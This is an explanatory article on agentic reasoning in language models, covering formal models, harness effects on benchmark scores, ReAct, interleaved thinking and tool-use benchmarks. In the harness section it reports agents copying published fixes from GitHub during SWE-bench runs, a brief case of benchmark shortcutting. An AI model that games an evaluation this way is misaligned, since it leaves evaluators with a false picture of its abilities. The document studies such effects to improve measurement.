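# Agentic reasoning in large language models: reasoning and acting in an environment

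## What agentic reasoning is

Agentic reasoning is the ability of a language model to reason and act in an environment, where each action changes the information the model receives next and often what it can still do. A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment from the text so far, picks one and repeats. Agentic reasoning is needed when the model has to look something up, try something out or change something before it can finish a task. Most tests of how well language models reason have instead supplied everything the model needs in the question.

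Suppose a user writes in the prompt, the text given to the model, that Alice spent 5 dollars on ice cream and 20 dollars on a book, and asks for the total. The model may write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers 25. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this static reasoning in *GSM-Agent*, and they built a benchmark by converting such problems into a different kind of task.

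Suppose both prices are moved out of the prompt and stored as separate documents in a database with thousands of others, so that the prompt contains only the question of how much Alice spent. The addition is as easy as before, but the model now has to work out that it lacks the prices, choose search words, read the results, notice that only one purchase has turned up, search again, and decide when to stop. That last decision is harder than it looks because nothing in the database marks a document as the last one, whereas the original prompt showed that there were two purchases.

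The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn from the results of their own actions. The environment is whatever the model acts on, which in this example is the database and its search engine but could also be a website, a code repository or a game. The state is the set of facts about the environment at a given moment. An observation is what the model receives of the state, which is rarely all of it. Here it is the handful of documents that a search returns. An action is anything the model outputs that the environment responds to. A tool call is an action that sends outside software a structured request with a tool name and arguments. The language model serves as the policy, the rule that picks the next thought and action given everything so far. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, with its thoughts, actions and observations in order.

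*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from WebShop, a simulated online store. Each observation consists of the current web page and the shopper's instruction. The model reads the history and emits a short text command, such as a search or a click on the "buy now" button. The store returns the next page, a reward, and a signal for whether the episode is over. A search changes only the page on display, but a click on "buy now" commits the model to a purchase that it cannot undo by reasoning further.

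### The formal model

Most papers combine these pieces into a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means the state is hidden, so the policy must choose actions based on observations. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the environment's part of the model as a set of possible states, a set of possible actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. A reward function scores what happens, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count less than earlier ones.

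The survey by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), which came out in January 2026 with Wei as first author and in a revised version that September, adds a space of thoughts and keeps it apart from the space of actions. At each step the model has a history: every observation up to now, and every earlier thought and action. The policy then splits into two factors:

p(thought, action | history) = p(thought | history) × p(action | history, thought)

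Suppose the history in Alice's case contains the question and the ice cream receipt. The model then writes, with some probability, that there may be other purchases. Once it has written this, it is likely to search again and unlikely to answer "5 dollars".

The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any two random variables. It also holds with the roles exchanged, as p(action | history) × p(thought | history, action), which would suit a model that acts first and explains its action afterwards. No experiment could refute either version. Which one suits a system depends on whether it produces the thought or the action first.

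The model generates a thought before it chooses an action, and the thought is part of its input when it chooses. The thought can therefore influence the action, but it does not always do so. If the model would have issued the same search whatever it had written beforehand, the equation still holds, but the thought had no effect. Experiments on particular models are needed to determine whether their thoughts affect their actions.

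The environment also has to answer. Written out in full, one step of a trajectory has four factors:

p(observation | state) × p(thought | history) × p(action | history, thought) × p(next state | state, action)

The outer two factors belong to the environment, and neither includes the thought, so a thought can affect the environment only through the action it leads to. A model can consider and reject twenty purchases without changing the store. The environment affects later thoughts only through observations. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) builds its design on this separation, with a reasoning space between observation and action where the system can plan and check candidate actions without affecting the environment.

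This second fact separates agentic from static reasoning. The factorised policy alone is not enough, because Liu and colleagues count a final answer as an action, so a model that thinks for a while and then answers 25 also satisfies their equation. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes the two by the number of steps. In its one-step case, the only state is a single prompt, and the episode ends when the model responds. In its agentic case, there is more than one step, and the state changes with what the model does. A step here is an exchange with the environment, so a fifty-page chain of thought that ends in one answer still counts as one step.

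Papers use the word "state" in conflicting ways. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses it for the current context, meaning the text available to the model, whereas Liu and colleagues warn against confusing the context with the state of the environment. For example, a model's context may contain a page that lists an item as in stock after another customer has bought the last one. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* also replaces the written chain of thought at each turn with a block of internal computation that produces no text. The factorisation still applies, because it requires only that some thinking come before the action.

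### Competing definitions

Researchers agree more on the mathematics than on what the term "agentic reasoning" should cover. Liu and colleagues define it as reasoning that serves as the central mechanism organising everything else an agent does. They include planning, tool use and search; adaptation through feedback and memory; and coordination among several agents. They also include both methods that train the model's parameters and methods that leave them unchanged. This definition is broad enough for the survey to bring together literatures that rarely cite each other, but it is of little help in deciding whether a given system reasons agentically. Their contrast between ordinary and agentic reasoning also goes further than their formal model, because it lists continual improvement as an agentic trait, while an agent with fixed parameters and no memory between tasks still fits the model.

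Zhu and colleagues define agentic reasoning much more narrowly, as the ability to combine tool use, "especially search," with reasoning. In their fuller account, the model must also choose what to read and what to ask next, judge when a result needs checking, and abandon searches that lead nowhere. This narrow definition allows a clean experiment, in which a model gets the same problem with and without its premises and the results are compared. The definition reasonably leaves out systems with several agents and learning across tasks. It also puts little weight on actions that change the environment. The two tools in their benchmark fetch documents, and the model cannot damage the database.

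*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic language models as systems that reason, act and interact. "Interact" here refers to a social environment with other agents, while exchanges with a website or a database count as "act". Plaat and colleagues apply the definition loosely, and say that some of the work they review lacks one or more of the three elements. A strict reading would exclude a coding agent that works alone in a repository. Three of the survey's authors have since moved away from the social requirement in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), which treats assisting people and interacting with other agents as two uses of the same technology. The textbook defines agents as things that perform actions, observe the effects, and use the feedback to adapt how they act.

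*Generative to Agentic AI* (Schneider, 2025) gives a further definition, which requires complex reasoning with planning and reflection, interaction with an environment, and elaborate tool use. The words "complex" and "elaborate" make the definition a matter of degree, and requiring tool use excludes some cases that most researchers would want to include.

From here on, agentic reasoning means reasoning and acting jointly in an environment, so that thoughts guide actions and the results of actions change later thoughts. This definition combines Liu and colleagues' formal model of a single agent on a single task with Zhu and colleagues' contrast between static and agentic reasoning. Agentic reasoning doesn't require tools, other agents, or learning that changes the policy. A fixed policy can behave differently after a failed search because the failure is now part of its input history.

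### What a score measures

A language model by itself only produces text. If it writes a search command, for example, other software has to recognise the command, run the search, and add the results to the model's input. That software is called the harness, or in some papers the scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the harness's work into three procedures: one selects what the model sees, one carries out the model's actions and updates the record, and one determines when the episode ends. On this account, an agent is a model combined with a harness.

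The harness is therefore part of the equation for the policy. The model receives only the version of the history that the harness prepares, which may omit old pages or replace them with a summary. Two harnesses can give the same model different input after identical events.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, hold that any reported result belongs to a configured system with four parts, S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the harness, in which they include prompts, memory, tool descriptions, retry rules, credential handling and user controls. E is the environment, with its admissible actions and their consequences. U is the delegator, the user or institution that sets the objective and grants authority to act. People affected by the actions are not part of U, since they may not have delegated anything. Zhu and Cai conclude that "model performance" is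 often a property of the whole system. Changing the available commands or the format of feedback can alter outcomes even when the model stays the same.

They also distinguish three kinds of improvement that people tend to call more autonomy. A model may choose better actions through the same interface, a harness may provide access to more tools and devices, or the checks on authorisation, verification and recovery may become more reliable. For example, giving a system a mouse and keyboard lets it reach almost any program, but doesn't necessarily make it better at using them or easier to check.

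The size of the harness's effect is in dispute. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) that the harness often matters at least as much as the choice of model when tasks are long and the models are of similar strength. Their clearest figures come from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gap of 9.5 points. Six leading models in the standardised harness differed by only 4.9 points.

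Most figures of this kind come from single runs, and an agent that repeats the same benchmark does not get the same score. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real code repositories, and then reran many of the combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same combination. Averaged over the seven models, no harness was better than another. This is better evidence than a comparison of leaderboard entries, and it suggests that a good part of the effect people have credited to harnesses is noise.

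*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It fitted a statistical model across many benchmarks and found that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. But that ratio depends on which models are in the pool, and including some weak ones will make the choice of model look decisive. Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to models of comparable strength, and Liu and Han's data offer some support for that restricted claim. Four of their models performed similarly, solving between 18 and 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each run. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash alone covered most of that range, solving 20 or 21 tasks in one harness and 27 in another.

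The harness effects that remain after reruns depend on the particular pairing of harness and model. OpenCode, one of the three harnesses, led another by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With Qwen3.8-27B, on a larger set of tasks, it trailed both others by 8 to 9 points. This deficit coincided with responses being cut off at a length limit, which OpenCode does not continue. Averaging over models hides such effects because they cancel out. The benchmark matters too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different harnesses rank the same models and found a reliability of 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the second figure has a very wide margin of error.

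Zhu and Cai's point still holds whether or not the harness matters more than the model. If the best harness for one model is the worst for another, a score describes the model and harness together, even if harnesses make no difference on average. The score also depends on the environment, so the description should include that too. Liu and Han found that in early runs with web access, agents using the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials, which meant the benchmark was partly measuring the ability to find someone else's answer. They discarded those runs and cut the network connection.

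### Three boundary cases

A model that receives a long multiplication, sends it to a calculator and reports the product is a borderline case of agentic reasoning. Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, the documentation of a software library for building agents, treats agency as a spectrum that runs from no influence on the program's course, through a single tool call, to a loop that the model itself keeps going. The calculator case falls partway along that spectrum. Under the definition adopted above, its classification depends on where the product goes. If the software prints the product straight to the user, the model never sees an observation, and this is static reasoning with the arithmetic done elsewhere. If the product returns to the model, the loop has closed once, and the case barely qualifies because the model only has to copy a number. It becomes a clear instance when the result could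 change what happens next, for example when the calculator returns an error and the model has to find the mistake in its own request.

A fixed workflow does not count as agentic reasoning, however many steps it has. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines a workflow as a system in which code written in advance determines the path through the model calls and tools, whereas an agent directs its own process. In one of its example workflows, a model writes an outline, the system checks the outline against some criteria, and a model then writes the document. Each step works on the result of the one before, but the programmer chose the order. In the terms of the formal model, the next operation is the same whatever the thought was, so the thought guides only the text of its own step. Anthropic calls both workflows and agents "agentic systems," a broader label than agentic reasoning.

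Designs that mix workflows and agents are common. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* describes workflows that follow a fixed sequence of steps, each containing an agent with its own tools. Only the reasoning inside the steps is agentic. It is harder to classify a system in which one model call drafts a text, another criticises it, and the drafting call tries again. This is a workflow with a loop if the critic counts as part of the system, but it meets the definition of agentic reasoning if the critic counts as part of the drafting call's environment, because the drafting call then acts, observes and revises. The formal model requires a line between agent and environment but does not specify where to draw it.

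The last case is a model that plays a text adventure with no outside tools. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 interactive fiction games from Infocom. At each turn, the model receives the game's latest description and the full record of earlier observations, reasoning and commands. It then writes brief reasoning and one command, for up to 500 steps per run. This setup matches the formal model almost term by term, and a wrong move can leave the player dead or stuck. An earlier benchmark, *BALROG* (2024), also tests agents entirely through games and has both "agentic" and "reasoning" in its title.

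So agentic reasoning does not require tools, and definitions that mention them are too narrow. The game's command line could itself be called a tool, with the typed command as its argument. But if every channel through which a model can act is a tool, then "agentic reasoning needs tools" means only that a model needs some way to act, and "tool" no longer refers specifically to calculators, search engines and other software that a model can use or do without.

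Even without tools, a model's results depend partly on the software around it. Phan and colleagues wanted to measure the model's own abilities more directly than tests with elaborate supporting software do. Their setup still gives the model the full, untruncated history and saves the game after every step so that the model can return to any earlier point. Models played notably better with this save-and-restore feature than without it.

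## How reasoning and acting alternate

An agent works in turns. A turn begins when the harness sends the model its context, and it ends when the harness has added the result of the model's action to that context. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, write the context before turn k as

H(k) = (P, S(1), …, S(k−1))

P contains the harness's standing instructions, the tool definitions and the task, and each S is one earlier turn.

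The model continues this text, usually with a thought. The thought draws an explicit conclusion from the context and what the model learned in training, without adding any information from the environment, and the next action can build on that conclusion. The model then writes an action. In older systems, the action is a line of text after a label, and the harness extracts the command by matching a pattern. In newer ones, the model emits a structured tool call. In both cases, the harness has to stop the model after the action, because otherwise the model may well write a plausible observation itself. If the command was malformed, the observation is an error message.

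The loop stops when the model gives a final answer, the environment ends the episode, or the harness reaches a limit on turns or tokens.

The trace below is an invented example in the style of ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. The task is to put a clean mug on the desk. The agent moves automatically to any object it names, which keeps the trace short.

| Turn | Thought | Action | Observation |
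|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to find a mug, wash it in the sink and put it on the desk. Mugs are usually by the coffee machine. | look at coffee machine | By the coffee machine you see a spoon. |
| 2 | There is no mug here, so I can't pick one up yet. Someone may have left a used one on the side table. | look at side table | On the side table you see a lamp and a mug. |
| 3 | (none) | take mug | You pick up the mug. |
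| 4 | The task asks for a clean mug, so the sink comes before the desk. | wash mug in sink | The mug is now clean. |
| 5 | Only the last step is left. | put mug on desk | The mug is on the desk. Task complete. |

The first observation contradicts the plan, so in its second thought the model replaces its guess about where the mug is and keeps the rest of the plan. A model that writes no thoughts has to choose the next command directly from the raw record of earlier commands and observations. It may try to take a mug from the coffee machine because that was the obvious next step, and then try again.

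### ReAct

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method of alternating reasoning and acting. Without thoughts between its actions, the model kept trying to use a pepper shaker that was not in the sink where it was looking.

ReAct treats a thought as one more kind of action. If A is the set of actions the environment accepts and L is the set of all pieces of text, the agent chooses from A ∪ L. A choice from L is a thought. It leaves the environment unchanged, returns no observation, and only adds to the context for later choices. The factorised policy in the previous section puts a thought before every action, but here the model may skip the thought, as in turn 3 of the trace.

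Yao and colleagues did no training for their main results. They gave PaLM-540B, a large Google model, one to six worked examples in which people had written out thoughts, actions and observations. For comparison, they deleted the thoughts from the same examples to test acting alone, and deleted the actions and observations to test reasoning alone.

| Method | ALFWorld, success with best prompt | WebShop, success | HotpotQA, exact match |
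|---|---|---|---|
| Acting only | 45% | 30.1% | 25.7% |
| Reasoning only | not run | not run | 29.4% |
| ReAct | 71% | 40.0% | 27.4% |

ALFWorld and WebShop have no reasoning-only figures because a model that cannot act cannot move a mug or buy anything. On ALFWorld, even the worst of six ReAct prompts (48%) beat the best acting-only prompt. On WebShop, ReAct fell well short of expert humans, who succeeded 59.6% of the time.

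On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more Wikipedia articles, ReAct scored lower than plain chain of thought, and further below a version that sampled 21 chains and took the majority answer (33.4%). The best result, 35.1%, came from running ReAct and falling back on that majority vote when ReAct produced no answer within seven steps. On Fever, a fact-checking benchmark, ReAct scored higher than plain chain of thought, 60.9% to 56.3%.

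Yao and colleagues read samples of the HotpotQA runs to find out why. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures but none of ReAct's, because ReAct looked things up. But the model reasoned worse when it had to keep stopping to act. Reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for chain of thought, and included loops in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that returned nothing useful.

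These numbers are now dated, since they describe a 2022 model that had to learn the format from examples in its prompt. The main criticism of the result also concerns that dependence. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the ALFWorld performance to the close resemblance between the examples and the test tasks, not to the interleaving or the content of the thoughts. Changes as small as swapping in synonyms affected the results. The 23-point gap between ReAct's own best and worst prompts fits this account. However, resemblance alone doesn't explain why deleting the thoughts from the same examples lowered performance so much, and the criticism hardly applies to models that think without being shown how.

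### Thinking between tool calls

Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, made the worked examples unnecessary. They also raised the new question of where in the loop the model should think. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer MiniMax, distinguishes three arrangements. The model can do all its thinking before the first action, so it can't revise its reasoning in response to what it observes. It can think at every turn but lose its earlier thoughts each time. Or it can think at every turn and keep its earlier thoughts, which MiniMax calls interleaved thinking.

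An early workaround was a tool that only gives the model a place to write. A call to this tool is in effect a ReAct thought. Anthropic added such a "think" tool to Claude and reported gains on τ-Bench, a test of customer service agents. The tool was enough by itself in the retail part, but the harder airline part also needed careful prompting. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) tested a similar tool on a set of visual puzzles. Removing it lowered the agent's score from 57.5% to 51.75%, with a confidence interval for the loss of 2.5 to 9 points, and reduced the cost by about a third.

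According to MacStories, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to think between tool calls without any such device. MiniMax's M2 followed that autumn. These models were trained to think at each turn, so nobody needed to prompt them to do it. vLLM's *Interleaved Thinking*, the documentation of a program for running models, warns users that this thinking uses more tokens and adds delay.

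The harness still decides whether the old thoughts stay in the context:

- kept: H(t+1) = H(t) + thought + action + observation
- dropped: H(t+1) = H(t) + action + observation

Many applications dropped earlier thoughts by accident because, according to MiniMax (2025), the most widely used format for sending requests to models had no way to pass them back. The company ran M2 with and without its earlier thoughts on five benchmarks. Dropping them lowered the score from 87 to 64 on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-Bench, and from 44.0 to 31.4 on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. The losses were smaller on GAIA (75.7 to 67.9) and xBench (72.0 to 66.0), and smallest on SWE-bench Verified (69.4 to 67.2).

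The model could think at every turn in both conditions, so the experiment measures the benefit of keeping earlier thoughts in the history, not the benefit of thinking itself. MiniMax was also testing its own product and does not report the number of runs. Because it trained M2 on trajectories that included the thoughts, some of the drop in performance may come from giving the model an unfamiliar kind of history.

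Wang and colleagues got the opposite result with another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. On 80 long tasks covering office work, coding, security and the web, deleting all past thinking raised the average score from 62.7 to 71.8. That average deserves little weight because most of the gain came from the security tasks, where the score rose by 23 points, while the coding score barely changed.

Deleting a random 5% of the reasoning also raised the security score by 20 points. A cut that small is unlikely to have helped that much by removing unhelpful text, so the unmodified agent probably did unusually badly on those tasks for some other reason.

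In controlled tests by Wang and colleagues, an agent starting from a fixed point in a task scored 0.872 with either its full reasoning history or only its latest thoughts, but 0.675 with all its reasoning deleted. Once an agent had written the relevant code to disk, however, clearing its reasoning left the score unchanged. The researchers conclude that a thought matters while it is the only record of a plan or conclusion, and becomes replaceable once its content is in a file, a tool's output or an error message. This would also explain why MiniMax saw the smallest loss on software repair, where most of the work ends up in files.

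Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, measured how earlier reasoning affects single turns rather than final scores. They sampled Kimi-K3's next action 16 times with all earlier reasoning in its context and 16 times with that reasoning deleted, then tested whether the two sets of actions differed. They differed in 25% of turns on SWE-bench Verified and in 37.9% on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of general tool use where the environment stores less of the agent's work. When the researchers deleted only passages that another model had marked as waste, such as restatements of a plan, the figures fell to 3.0% and 10.5%. The test would flag about 5% of turns by chance, so the 3.0% is no sign of an effect. Pruning such passages while the agent ran removed 41 to 46% of its reasoning and largely preserved its performance.

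The benefit of keeping thoughts may not extend to conversation without tools. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) found that keeping them lowered the average result in three of four such settings and raised it slightly in the fourth.

### More thinking or more acting

An agent with a limited budget can use it for longer thoughts or more turns. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) argued that reasoning models favour thought too heavily. They collected about 4,000 trajectories from 19 models on SWE-bench Verified and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each from 0 to 10 for overthinking, which means relying on internal reasoning where the agent should have sought or used feedback. Claude was not told whether the fix had worked. Some agents kept planning and hardly acted. Others issued a series of dependent actions without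 waiting for the result of the first, or gave up because they predicted failure without testing it.

Models with higher overthinking scores solved fewer issues. Reasoning models had an average score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. Smaller models overthink more and solve fewer issues, so part of this correlation may reflect weak models. A hard task could also cause both the long deliberation and the failure.

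More reasoning also does not necessarily mean more overthinking in this sense. OpenAI's o1 had a higher overthinking score at low reasoning effort (2.8) than at high effort (2.4), and it solved fewer issues (21.0% against 29.1%). The high setting cost $1,400 and the low one $400. Running the low setting twice and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score solved 27.3% for $800. The largest change came from letting o1 issue structured tool calls natively, after which it solved 47.7% and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. Cuadron and colleagues caution that native tool calls made much less difference on another benchmark, where the score rose from 36% to 41%.

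In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared using extra tokens to think more before each action with using them to act more. Their agent, built on the small model Gemma 3 12B, worked on 62 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. It succeeded on 14.8% of tasks with no thoughts and on 23.8% with a short thought before each action. They then tried different ways of using extra tokens. Telling the agent to wait and think again before each action raised success to about 26%. Sampling several candidate actions and taking a vote helped least. Telling the agent to check again after it declared the task finished, which often sent it back to the website, raised success to 28% or more.

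Shen and colleagues argue that another step can bring in new information, while a longer thought only rearranges what the agent already has. The explanation is sound, but the evidence for it is thin, since the gap between 26% and 28% on 62 tasks is about one task. The gain from having any thought at all was about twice the gain from the extra checking. Repeated prompts to check also led the agent to replace right answers with wrong ones, notably on map tasks. Shen and colleagues later trained an agent to use longer interactions, which worked better than prompting.

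Longer thinking is worthwhile when the context already contains the information needed for a decision but combining it is difficult, or when the action cannot be undone, like the "buy now" click in WebShop. Taking another action is better when one quick query would supply a missing fact. Newer work mostly fits this division. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which thinking made an agent worse. In one, the agent worked through a computation in its reasoning and got it wrong, whereas the same agent without thinking ran code. In another, the agent concluded that an online document was inaccessible and never tried to open it.

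*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 as controllers of simulated bodies. Thinking before each action improved perception and planning but lowered success on precise movements such as alignment. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) found both over-reasoning and under-reasoning in one agent setup. One was more common on mathematics problems and the other on GAIA's assistant tasks. The runs classed as over-reasoning also used more tool calls, so an agent can waste both reasoning and actions in the same run.

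### Does the thought cause the action?

The factorised policy leaves open whether the action depends on the thought. We can test this by changing the thought and checking whether the action changes too, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) proposes for models that control vehicles.

In an early example from Yao and colleagues, a person edited an agent's thoughts during a failing ALFWorld run, deleting a false sentence from one thought and adding hints to another thought. The agent then succeeded, but this was a single case, and the hints supplied new information.

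*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning controls its actions, using 400 choices between two ALFWorld actions. When the experimenters replaced the model's reasoning with a plausible but wrong argument, the original model followed it 81.75% of the time and chose correctly in only 2.25% of cases. After training in judging actions, the model followed the wrong argument 28.25% of the time. Written reasoning can therefore control the action, but how strongly it does so depends on training. The trained model still chose correctly in most cases when it had to act without any reasoning, with accuracy falling only from 86.5% to 80.75%.

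Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tracked how an agent's decisions form while it reasons. Their agent, built on gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. At many points in each thought, they interrupted the model and forced it to choose a direction. The probability of the direction it eventually took rose from 0.35 early in the thought to 0.92 by the last quarter. The preferred direction changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the thought. When the model stated its decision outright, it did so a median of 523 tokens after its preference had settled.

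The first half of the thought therefore seems to influence the model's choice, while much of the second half comes after the model has already chosen. A transplant experiment supports this causal interpretation. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a thought from a different decision and forced it to choose, its choice followed the transplanted text. Editing the model's internal activations during reasoning gave them much less control over its choice.

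A model can have the right information and still take the wrong action. In three examined failures, the model moved into a wall even though, when asked, it correctly answered that the wall blocked that direction. The question was asked in a separate query, so the correct answer may never have appeared in the thought that led to the move.

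## What tool use covers and what it leaves out

Most current agents act by calling tools, but a test of tool calls covers only some of the decisions an agent makes. A high score on such a test is therefore not proof that a model can reason in an environment.

### How a tool call works

Before the first turn, the harness puts a description of each tool into the context, with the tool's name, a sentence or two about its purpose, and the arguments it accepts and their types. The model then writes a call. *ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example Search[query="latest fashion", top_k=10], where query is the text to look for and top_k is the number of results. The harness runs the call and returns the output as text.

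Before running a call, Kokane and colleagues' harness checks that it can parse the text, that the tool exists, that the tool accepts the named arguments, and that the values have the right type. If a check fails, the call doesn't run and the model receives a correction, such as a list of the available tools. The harness doesn't check whether the call makes sense for the task, so a search for "latest fashion" passes even if the user asked about the weather.

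According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), Toolformer showed in 2023 that a language model could learn when and how to call tools such as calculators and search engines, largely without human labels. Tool use also requires decisions beyond when and how to make a call. To find out what Alice spent, a model has to decide whether to search or answer from what it has, which tool to use, and what search words to give it. A written call shows the outcome of these three decisions. The model then has to judge whether the receipt it gets back concerns the right Alice, what to look for next, and when it has found every purchase, none of which the call shows.

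Kokane and colleagues sorted the errors that models made on 150 requests into seven types:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Too few calls | The user wants a film's details and where to stream it, and GPT-4 fetches only the details. |
| Wrong argument value | The user wants jokes about food, and GPT-3.5 requests the category "workplace". |
| Invented argument name | A model writes "releasestart" when the tool's argument is "startyear". |
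| Wrong argument type | A model passes the text "True" where the tool expects a logical value. |
| Repeated call | A model issues the same call again although it keeps failing. |
| Invented tool name | A model calls a tool that is not on its list. |
| Invalid format | The harness cannot parse the model's text as a call. |

Five of these errors show up within a single call. Repeated calls and missing calls show up only across a sequence of calls, and missing calls were the most common error. GPT-4o scored 0.59 on missing calls and between 0.88 and 0.94 on the other six types, where 1 means no errors. Often a model answered the first part of a request and ended there, so the weakest point was already deciding when to stop. These models came out between 2023 and early 2025, and the scores would be higher today.

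### What function-calling tests score

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of tool calls and reports that leading models excelled at single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory, dynamic decision-making and long-horizon reasoning.

In a single-turn item, the model receives a request and some tool descriptions, and the scorer compares the structure of its call with that of a reference call. Some requests fit none of the tools, and the right response is to make no call. The multi-turn part has 800 scripted conversations in which the model operates simulated services such as a file system, a trading account or a travel agency. After each user turn, the scorer compares the state of the services with the state a reference solution produces, and checks that the model has obtained every output the reference solution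 obtained.

The same model can score very differently on simple calls and multi-turn tasks. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a small model got 95.5% of simple Python calls right but only 21.9% of multi-turn items. Further training raised the multi-turn score to 26.6% and left the simple-call score unchanged, but the model's score for recognising requests that fit no tool fell from 88.8% to 75.0% on one set of items. In an extreme case, reported in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), the Italian model of the title scored 1% on the multi-turn part.

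Larger models generally do better but are still far from perfect. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) measured multi-turn scores of 64.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 49.1% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small open model specialised in tool calls, scored higher than both, at 70.1%.

An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be a better agent than Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the test's design explains part of the result. Two of the four multi-turn categories remove a piece of information or a tool from one turn. For example, the user might ask the model to buy shares without naming the company. The model should then ask for what is missing, according to the benchmark's own definition. But the reference solution contains no call on that turn, so the scorer skips it, as Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing*. Asking therefore gets no credit, and a guess is penalized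 only if it disrupts a later turn. If the model asks again on a later turn that requires a call, the scripted user can't reply, and the missing call fails the whole item.

Liu and Han paired 223 of these incomplete requests with complete versions. They then measured how often a model attempted an action that changes the environment when the request was complete, and how often it held back when the request was incomplete. A model that always acts and a model that always asks both score 50% on this measure. GPT-5.4 scored highest of seven models, at 80.7%, but ranked sixth on the official score for the same incomplete requests, at 32.7%.

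An instruction to act and not to ask raised GPT-5.4's official score by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, but did not detectably improve its decisions. The model acted more often both when it should have and when it shouldn't have. In most of the conversations that changed from fail to pass, the model had gone silent on a later turn without the instruction and kept going with it. GPT-5.4's official score of 34.0% over all 800 items is therefore a poor measure of how well it decides when to act, and some of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn scores comes from penalising caution.

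The scorer also doesn't penalize wasted steps. Kovalenko and Redchych point out that a model can delete a file and recreate it, or read the same inbox four times, and still get full marks if the final state is right. The table shows which decisions each part of the leaderboard covers.

| Decision | Single-turn items | Multi-turn items |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to call a tool | Yes, through requests that fit no tool | In part: omitting a required call fails the item, but a justified question earns nothing |
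| Which tool and which arguments | Yes, against a reference call | Through the resulting state and outputs |
| How to read the result | No | Only if a later call depends on it |
| What to do next | No | Through the resulting state and outputs |
| When to stop | No | Stopping early fails the item, but extra calls are usually free |

### GSM-Agent

The decisions in the lower half of that table are easier to study in a task where the calls themselves are trivial. GSM-Agent, the source of the example about Alice, comes close to this. Zhu and colleagues built it from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to split each problem into a question and its premises, then turn each premise into a realistic document such as a receipt or a chat message.

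Many problems share names, so the researchers added dates to distinguish one Alice from another. They also removed the names from the text of 30% of the documents, so that an agent could not find everything just by searching for "Alice". They kept only the problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve when given all the relevant documents. This left 7,323 problems and a database of 32,315 documents, an average of 4.4 per problem.

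The agent has two tools. Search takes a piece of text and returns the five documents closest to it in meaning. NextPage takes no argument and returns the next five, up to a total of 100 documents per search. These calls are so simple that it is almost impossible to format them incorrectly. Each model attempted a sample of 100 problems in a ReAct loop, with at most 50 tool calls per problem. Zhu and colleagues averaged three runs for each model except Claude, which they ran once.

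| Model | Correct answers | Tool calls per problem | Problems where it found every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68.5% | 13.3 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 10.0 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 7.4 | 42% |
| Grok-4 | 53.0% | 7.2 | 42% |
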